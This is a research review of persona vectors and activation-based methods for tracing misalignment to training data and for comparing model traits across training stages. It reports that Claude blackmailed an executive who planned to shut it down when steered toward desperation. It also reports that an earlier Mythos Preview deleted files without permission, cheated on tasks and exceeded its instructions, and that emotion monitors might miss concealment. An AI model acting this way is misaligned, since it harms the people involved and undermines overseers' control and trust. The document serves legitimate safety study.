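The projection difference is one of several methods of data attribution, which try to identify the training examples responsible for a behaviour. An older method, the influence function, estimates how the model would change if one training example counted slightly more. It usually measures the effect on a particular response, so it can favour examples that merely share words or topics with that response. Concept Influence, the method that Kowal and colleagues propose, measures the effect on the projection onto a persona vector instead. Apart from its sign, the influence of a training example z is

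I(z) = g_v · H⁻¹g_z

Here g_z measures how the model's error on the example changes with each weight, and g_v measures how the projection changes with each weight. The Hessian H describes how the error curves as the weights change together. An example has a large influence if learning from it would change the weights in a way that changes the projection.

Kowal and colleagues show how the projection difference follows from this formula after three simplifications:

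1. Ignore the curvature by treating H as the identity matrix, which leaves g_v · g_z.
2. Ignore the details of how the weights produce activations on different texts. What remains is the persona vector multiplied by the gradient of the error with respect to the activations.
3. Replace that gradient with the difference between the activations for the training response and for the model's own response.

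The third step is a rough substitution, so the derivation explains why the projection difference might work but doesn't guarantee that it will. Leaving out the model's own response gives an even simpler method, a plain projection, which the paper calls Vector Filter. Kowal and colleagues timed all four methods on 1,000 examples.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |
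| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The projection difference takes longer than Vector Filter mainly because the model has to generate its own responses. At these rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours with Vector Filter, 39 hours with the projection difference and 13.5 days with Concept Influence. The times for the last two methods in the table exclude calculating the inverse Hessian, which is slow and needs a lot of memory.

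To compare accuracy, Kowal and colleagues mixed equal parts harmful and benign examples in four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and maths with mistakes. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, retrained the model and had a judge score it for evil or sycophancy. For evil in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The projection methods were competitive on opinions and medical advice but much worse on maths, where Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. This is a serious weakness because developers most need a warning about data like flawed maths.

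The projection difference did better on sycophancy, where it beat every other method on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the baseline helped because the original Qwen model was already somewhat sycophantic, so it was useful to know which examples would make it more so.

Another test used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Vector Filter, which needs the least computation of the methods, did best overall. A model trained on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest still scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8. Some of the improvement may come from using less data, since evil scores rose with the amount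 of training. All these evil scores are very low, so this test is weak evidence of how well the methods would work on a dataset with a strong effect.

Concept Influence had an advantage in these comparisons because it calculated g_v from the fine-tuned model's responses. A developer would have to train on the suspect data before using it this way, so it is better suited to explaining a change after it has happened. The projection methods need only the original model.

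### Preference data

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, adapted the idea to direct preference optimization, where each example contains an accepted and a rejected response. They subtracted the average activation for the rejected response from that for the accepted one, using the rejected response as the baseline instead of the model's own response. They ranked the 378,341 examples used to train OLMo 2 7B, an open model, by the cosine similarity between this difference and a direction for one harmful behaviour. The trained model refused harmful requests but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

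Xiao and Aranguri removed the top-ranked examples, retrained the model and measured how often it complied. The model complied 7.63% of the time when no examples were removed. They compared their method with LESS, which uses gradients, and with a language model that rated how toxic the responses were.

| Ranking method | Cost | 3,000 examples removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
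| Activation direction | $30 | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| Gradients (LESS) | $320 | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Toxicity judge | $500 | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |
| Random | – | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |

The activation direction cost less than a tenth as much as the alternatives and gave the lowest rate after 30,000 examples were removed. But the gradients and the judge were better at finding the worst 3,000 examples, which matters if a developer wants to discard as little data as possible. The rates after random removal vary by 1.5 percentage points with no clear trend, so small gaps in the table, such as the one between 3.10% and 3.30%, may be due to chance. As with Concept Influence, the researchers needed the trained model to build their direction, because they had to see the behaviour before they could trace it.

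### Attribution through sparse features

All of these methods start with a behaviour that someone has chosen to look for. When nobody knows what to look for, a sparse autoencoder can help. This is a separate network that breaks each activation down into a few active features from a large set. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used such features to examine 10,000 examples from the data that trained Tulu 3. Features for maths in the prompts occurred together with a feature for "hope" in the responses, because many answers to maths problems included the sentence "I hope it is correct". Persona vectors would probably have missed this pattern, since nobody would have thought to extract a vector for it.

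Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used sparse features to search for the origins of misalignment. They identified features that made four open models misaligned when amplified. For each of 23 of these features, they ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the feature, then fine-tuned the corresponding model on the top 1,000. The feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases, so the documents' initial activations usually predicted the direction of the change.

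They were much worse at forecasting behaviour. For three of the features, Vetter and colleagues turned the human-written documents into answers to suitable prompts, keeping their content and tone. Training on these produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that run 32% of answers were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these synthetic examples produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers with little incoherence. Synthetic examples based on random documents had a weaker effect, so the original documents' content contributed, but it was not enough on its own. Similarly, text *about* flattery, such as a novel with a fawning courtier, could score high on a persona vector without teaching a chatbot to flatter.

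Scoring a document with sparse features takes one pass through the model, much like a plain projection. It takes more work to train a sparse autoencoder, if no public one exists for the model, and to sort the candidate features by hand. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that this sorting is laborious and subjective.

### A screening test with false facts

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested persona vectors on data with no harmful content. They found that training a model on answers it believes to be false can cause emergent misalignment. In the open model Qwen3.6-27B, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 4% to more than 60% as the maths answers in the training data became more wrong.

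The researchers first used the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to examine 20 datasets of false answers. The datasets covered maths, trivia, cooking and sports, with five levels of wrongness in each. Within a subject, projections onto the dishonesty vector rose with the level of wrongness, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. But each subject had its own starting level, and when the researchers pooled all 20 datasets, dishonesty projections correlated at only 0.05 with the misalignment the data caused. Projections onto the overconfidence and machiavellianism vectors correlated more strongly, at 0.55 and 0.78. A developer could therefore use the dishonesty vector to compare two sets of sports questions, but not to set one threshold for all four subjects.

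In a second, more demanding test, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues created two datasets for each of several false facts, such as that Britain voted to remain in the European Union in 2016. For the "instructed" version, they told a model to answer questions based on the false claim and never to acknowledge that it was false. For the "immersive" version, they described a world in which the claim was true and told the model that it knew this. They removed these instructions before training, so the datasets contained only questions and answers.

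For each of the 12 facts, both versions taught the model to state the same falsehood, but the instructed version caused more misalignment on the standard questions for emergent misalignment. A good screening method should therefore rate the instructed dataset as more worrying. Two text filters gave no useful warning. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.25% of any false-fact dataset, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.25%, although both flagged more than 75% of a dataset of bad medical advice.

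The researchers extracted eight persona vectors from Qwen3.6-27B: evil, callousness, sycophancy, dishonesty, manipulativeness, machiavellianism, overconfidence and hallucination. Each vector had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out examples. They compared the two versions for seven of the facts, using 70 question templates that both shared. They expressed the differences in standard deviations, with positive values where the instructed version had the higher projection.

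| Direction | Instructed version compared with immersive version |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Clearly higher on all seven facts (+0.24 to +0.56) |
| Dishonesty | Higher on all seven, but clearly so on only four |
| Manipulativeness | Higher on all seven, but clearly so on only three |
| Overconfidence, machiavellianism, hallucination | Close to zero |
| Evil, callousness | Lower overall, with the immersive version higher on three facts each |

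A developer who relied on the evil vector would have preferred the wrong dataset. Both versions projected more strongly onto the hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness vectors than matched datasets of true answers did, so the vectors evidently detected the falsehoods. But the projections did not indicate how much harm training on those falsehoods would do.

The sycophancy result looks more promising, and it qualifies the claim in the paper's abstract that persona vectors cannot tell the two versions apart. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues warn against treating it as a sign of misalignment. The instructions for the more harmful version told the model to assert a claim and never qualify it, which is already a compliant stance. The vector may be measuring traces of that compliance in the answers. Agreement across seven facts doesn't rule this out, because the researchers used the same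 two framings for every fact, so any consistent difference in style would recur.

Subtracting the model's own responses as a baseline would not have helped. Both versions answered the same questions, so they would have had the same baseline, and subtracting it would not have changed the difference between their average projections.

The perfect AUROC scores are compatible with these poor results because the held-out examples were a much easier test. Suppose malicious examples project to between 7 and 9 on the evil vector and harmless ones to between 1 and 3, which gives an AUROC of 1.0. If a blunt tone adds 0.5 to any projection, it hardly matters here because the groups are at least 4 points apart. But suppose two datasets contain no open malice, and one should project 0.1 higher because it would make a model slightly more malicious. If the other is blunter, it will project 0.4 higher instead,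 and the projections will rank the datasets in the wrong order.

Anthropic's result on real conversations is consistent with this. Anthropic compared the extremes of a large, varied collection, where real differences in a trait may be large enough to outweigh differences in style. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared datasets with the same questions and false claims, so style could account for much of the remaining difference.

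A better test of the sycophancy projection would compare results across false facts. The instructed version caused far more misalignment than the immersive one for a false claim about Pluto, but barely more for some other facts. If the projection tracks misalignment, the gap in projections between the two versions should be largest where the gap in misalignment is largest. Researchers could also write each false fact in several more styles, including a compliant one that leads to little misalignment, and check whether the projection varies with style or with misalignment.

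## Comparing measurements across models and training stages

A developer who wants to use persona vectors to check whether a new chatbot is more sycophantic than the old one needs the same reading to represent the same amount of sycophancy in both models. The claim that persona vectors work across models could mean this, but it could also mean that the extraction method produces a working vector in each model, or that a vector from one model also works in the other. Neither of these guarantees that the readings are comparable.

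### Why equal readings can mean different things

Researchers can't project one model's activations onto a persona vector from a separately trained model without some kind of translation, because the two models' activation spaces are unrelated. The third number in one model's activations doesn't correspond to the third number in the other's. The activations may also differ in length. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 numbers per activation, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has 2,048.

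Comparison is easier between models with a common ancestor, because fine-tuning starts from weights that already give each number in a vector its role. When the standard procedure could not extract a vector from a model, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* successfully used one from a related fine-tuned variant.

Calculating one vector across two training stages is riskier, because the difference between the stages includes everything that training changed. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared three vectors for giving in to a user, one calculated across two stages and two within a single stage. The most effective vector came from a single stage, but its examples also contained an explicit apology or disagreement, which may explain its advantage.

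Even when each model has its own vector, researchers still have to choose which layers to compare. Persona vectors change direction sharply at certain layers, and Izawa and colleagues looked for a general change in processing that might explain this. In Llama, activations for ordinary text showed no such change at those layers, so pairing two models' layers by how they process ordinary text might not align the layers where their persona vectors become stable.

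The scale of the readings also differs between models. A common remedy is to standardize them against a baseline. If a model's projections on a set of ordinary prompts have an average of m and a standard deviation of d, a projection of s becomes

z = (s − m) / d

Suppose that projections track sycophancy scores perfectly in two models, along a straight line in each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
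| Average projection on ordinary prompts | 10 | 40 |
| Standard deviation of projections | 2 | 8 |
| Projection of a new response | 14 | 56 |
| Standardized reading | 2 | 2 |
| Average sycophancy score on ordinary prompts | 5 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 5 | 10 |
| Sycophancy score of the new response | 15 | 70 |

Standardizing removes the arbitrary difference in scale that made the response with a raw reading of 56 look four times as sycophantic as the one with a reading of 14. But it also removes real differences between models, because every model's average standardized reading on ordinary prompts is zero, however sycophantic the model is. Both new responses are two standard deviations above their own model's average, so they get the same standardized reading even though Model B is usually much more sycophantic.

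Researchers could preserve the difference by giving both models the same reference texts. Suppose a completely frank reply projects to 8 in Model A and 0 in Model B, while an extremely flattering one projects to 48 and 80. Researchers could set these two replies to 0% and 100% in each model. The new responses, which project to 14 and 56, would then fall at (14 − 8) / 40 = 15% and 56 / 80 = 70%, matching their scores. This works because the example assumes that sycophancy rises linearly with projection. In a real model, it might rise slowly along one part of the scale and quickly along another, as carelessness did when Feng and colleagues steered Qwen.

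### Following vectors through pretraining

Successive checkpoints of one model should be easier to compare than unrelated models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They used 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens into training.

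A model at this stage doesn't follow system prompts, so the researchers adapted the extraction method. Each prompt described a character called Alex who had either the trait or its opposite, then began a sentence about what Alex would do in some situation. The model continued the text, and the researchers extracted vectors from the continuations that passed the usual filter. They tested each vector by adding it while the same checkpoint continued 20 new, neutral prompts.

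Activations varied greatly in size between checkpoints, especially early ones, so the researchers set the strength of steering relative to that size:

a′ = a + cμ · v / ‖v‖

Here μ is the average activation length at that layer. With c = 0.5, the push is half as long as a typical activation at every checkpoint.

The vectors became usable after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may have existed earlier, but the text from earlier checkpoints was unsuitable for extracting them. The traits developed at different rates. Steering toward evil reached its full effect almost immediately, while steering toward humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

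As controls, the researchers also steered five checkpoints with random vectors and vectors computed from shuffled labels, scaled to the same size as the persona vectors. The persona vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large. For sycophancy, the controls lowered the score in 8 of 10 cases, while the persona vector raised it by up to 42.5 points. General disruption of the model therefore can't explain the results.

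Vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished chat model, although those from later checkpoints generally worked better. This is good evidence that a vector can transfer between stages of one model's training. It also suggests that these directions form during pretraining rather than during the later training as an assistant.

### The same push after preference training

After pretraining, OLMo went through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added the vectors from pretraining to the model at each of these stages. Supervised fine-tuning reduced only the effect on impoliteness. The effect on evil and sycophancy fell mainly after direct preference optimization, and reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly more.

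Steering toward evil appeared to work better after supervised fine-tuning than before it. The paper suggests that vectors are easier to extract from chat models, but this can't explain an increase for vectors that came from pretraining. The switch to a chat format may have contributed, because the researchers gave the pretrained model text to continue and the later versions chat prompts. The drop in steering's effect after preference training is easier to interpret, because the versions before and after that training both used the chat format.

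A push of the same relative size raises the relative projection equally in both versions, but it produced less malicious text after preference training. If projections measured without a push behave the same way, equal evil projections before and after this stage would not mean that the two versions were equally malicious. Dividing by the size of the activations would not correct this, because the change is in how strongly the later layers respond.

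### What a low similarity means for a reading

The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final vectors for the same traits. The similarity rose steadily, with the largest changes early in pretraining.

A similarity of 0.3 is far from accidental. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a similarity within 0.03 of zero. But it is an angle of about 73 degrees, so most of the early vector points somewhere else. If both vectors have a length of 1, the early vector e can be split into the final vector f and a remainder u at right angles to it:

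e = 0.3f + 0.95u

Steering with the early vector moves activations along the final vector by 30% of the push's length. If the push is half as long as a typical activation, this movement is 15% of that activation's length, which may be enough to change the model's behaviour. The part of the push perpendicular to the final vector might also contribute. Researchers could test this by steering with each part separately.

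Projections onto the early vector could still be misleading. Two vectors can have similar steering effects but rank responses differently if the responses vary enough along u, as in the example of (1, 0) and (1, 5). However, the preference probes of Gilg and colleagues gave related readings despite even lower similarities. Projecting the same unsteered responses onto both vectors and comparing each set of readings with trait scores would settle this. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared the vectors' directions and steering effects, so their study shows that early vectors can steer the finished model, but not that they can measure its traits.

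### One label, several kinds of evil

Even at a single checkpoint, the direction depended on the form of the text. For evil, Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted vectors from dialogues and short stories. The vectors from the three formats had similarities below 0.5 with one another, but nearly all of them steered text in the other formats. The story vector, for example, raised the evil score by 25.5 points in dialogues and 7.7 points in descriptions of Alex. Only the dialogue vector's effect on stories, an increase of 3.7 points, was not statistically significant.

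The three vectors also produced different kinds of evil, although harm as a means to an end was the most common with all of them. The vector from descriptions produced more attacks after a challenge to the ego, while the dialogue vector produced more harm justified by ideals and very little sadism. If measurements made with the vectors differ in the same way, two laboratories that extracted "evil" from different formats might disagree about which of two models was more evil.

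The choice between GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge is a much smaller threat to comparisons than the format of the text. Replacing the first with the second produced vectors with similarities of at least 0.93 to the originals for all four traits.

The content of a trait can also change during training. In the text used for extraction, sadism became more common early in OLMo's pretraining, while an indirect form of sycophancy, in which the model avoids confronting a problematic view, declined. Extracting a new vector at each checkpoint keeps it up to date with the model, but the new vector may represent a different mixture of behaviours. Researchers can instead keep the old vector so that the direction stays the same, but it may no longer match the trait.

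The researchers repeated the study with 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B, a multilingual open model with different training data. Its earliest available checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining, already yielded usable vectors. The vectors again became more like the final ones and transferred to the chat model, except that evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on it. Sadism again became more common, but indirect sycophancy did not decline.

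Assistant training seemed to weaken steering less in Apertus than in OLMo. This comparison is uncertain because the researchers steered Apertus more strongly in its chat version, which may have hidden some of the weakening. They raised the steering strength c from 0.2 in the pretrained version to 0.5 in the chat version for sycophancy, and from 0.15 to 0.7 for impoliteness.

### Which models researchers have tested

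The recipe has worked in several families of open models. The table lists the main examples and includes some variations on the method.

| Models | Parameters | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Four small models studied by Jain and colleagues | 0.5 to 3 billion | Six personality dimensions and sycophancy |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7 and 8 billion | Evil, sycophancy, hallucination and four others |
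| OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B | 7 and 8 billion | Four traits during pretraining |
| Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b | 8 and 20 billion | 53 traits |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | Eight traits, used to screen training data |
| Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B | 27, 32 and 70 billion | Roles and traits, used to study the Assistant Axis |

The recipe has been successful, but its results vary across models. For example, the humour vector lowered humour scores in gpt-oss-20b. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* leaves open whether its classification of traits would apply to other models.

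Most of the detailed tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two models in Anthropic's original study date from 2024 and are far less capable than current frontier systems. Developers generally don't publish the sizes of frontier systems, so the gap in parameters is unknown. Results from larger open models offer some evidence that the general approach scales. Anthropic's announcement of the Assistant Axis reports that steering models toward their usual assistant character significantly reduced harmful responses to 1,100 attempts to get around their safety training.

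### Readings from Claude

Outside researchers can't extract vectors from Claude because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that steering an open model to imitate Claude would reveal how the imitation works, not what produces Claude's own behaviour. Evidence about Claude's vectors therefore comes from Anthropic.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026). For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 stories about characters experiencing it. To get a vector for an emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral text.

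Steering with the vectors strongly affected Claude's behaviour. In one test, Claude learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude blackmailed him in 72% of runs when steered toward desperation and in 0% when steered toward calm by the same amount. Steering toward "loving" made Claude more sycophantic, and steering away made it less sycophantic but harsher.

These emotion vectors do not measure character traits, however. They came from stories about many characters, and they respond to the emotions of users and fictional people as well as Claude's. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors track the emotion relevant at a particular point in the text rather than a lasting state.

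The researchers used the same vectors to compare the finished Claude with its base model. Readings for emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" rose after the later training, while readings for "playful" and "enthusiastic" fell. They assumed that the vectors meant the same thing in both models. The finished model's replies were blunter and expressed more concern, which partly supports this assumption. But the changes on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with those on emotionally charged prompts, so some of the shift may be a general movement in activations, like the drift Hunter and colleagues found after fine-tuning.

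Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, appears to come closest to publishing trait projections for a released model. Anthropic released the model only to selected companies, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026). Anthropic mostly studied earlier versions of the model, including one that was more prone to destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission.

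Steering this version with persona vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. In similar, unsteered transcripts, projections onto such vectors were also lower just before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think. This is valuable evidence of criterion validity because it relates the vectors to actions in realistic coding work rather than to a judge's impression of the model's tone.

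Anthropic also gave the base model and the finished model the same partial transcripts. Projections onto the vectors for rigour were higher in the finished model, though the card doesn't say by how much. Anthropic considers this consistent with the model having learned to deliberate during training. Despite the higher projections, the finished model was evidently not more careful in every respect. In a separate test, it took only modestly fewer destructive actions than the base model and was more likely to cheat on tasks or exceed its instructions.

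Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual sparse features often changed during the later stages of training, so it could not explain changes in behaviour just by whether a feature had become more or less active. If the effects of persona vectors change in the same way, their readings are harder to compare across stages, because a higher reading for caution might affect behaviour differently in the finished model than in the base model.

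The card also compares emotion readings across several Claude models. Anthropic asked each model 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as how it felt about a conversation ending, and subtracted its average readings on simple factual questions. It then compared the results with the model's readings when a user was mildly distressed. Most models had similar emotional profiles in both cases, but Mythos Preview's sadness reading was clearly higher with distressed users than on questions about itself.

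Comparing two situations within each model avoids treating raw readings from different models as equivalent. But the result could mean either that Mythos Preview represented its own circumstances less negatively than other models did, or that it represented users' distress more negatively. To help distinguish these explanations, Anthropic added a set of demanding tasks to the comparison. Mythos Preview's joy readings were about the same on these tasks as on questions about itself, while other models' joy readings were higher on the tasks. This supports the first explanation, provided that the vectors represent the same emotions in every model.

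Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether emotion vectors represent emotions. The "desperate" vector might respond to situations people would describe as desperate, in which the model is running out of options. Peiris points out that steering toward paranoia, an emotion, and toward perfectionism, a personality trait, made the model more careful in the same way, as one would expect if both vectors signalled a risky situation. This evidence is inconclusive, since different emotions and traits can also lead to the same behaviour.

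Peiris proposes taking emotion readings from episodes in which the model concealed its actions. Anthropic reported sparse features for concealment and manipulation in those episodes, but no emotion readings. If the emotion readings were flat, a monitor based on them would miss this kind of misconduct. A similar check would help when comparing models, because a newer model that gets stuck less often could have lower desperation readings even if it reacted to being stuck just as the older one did.
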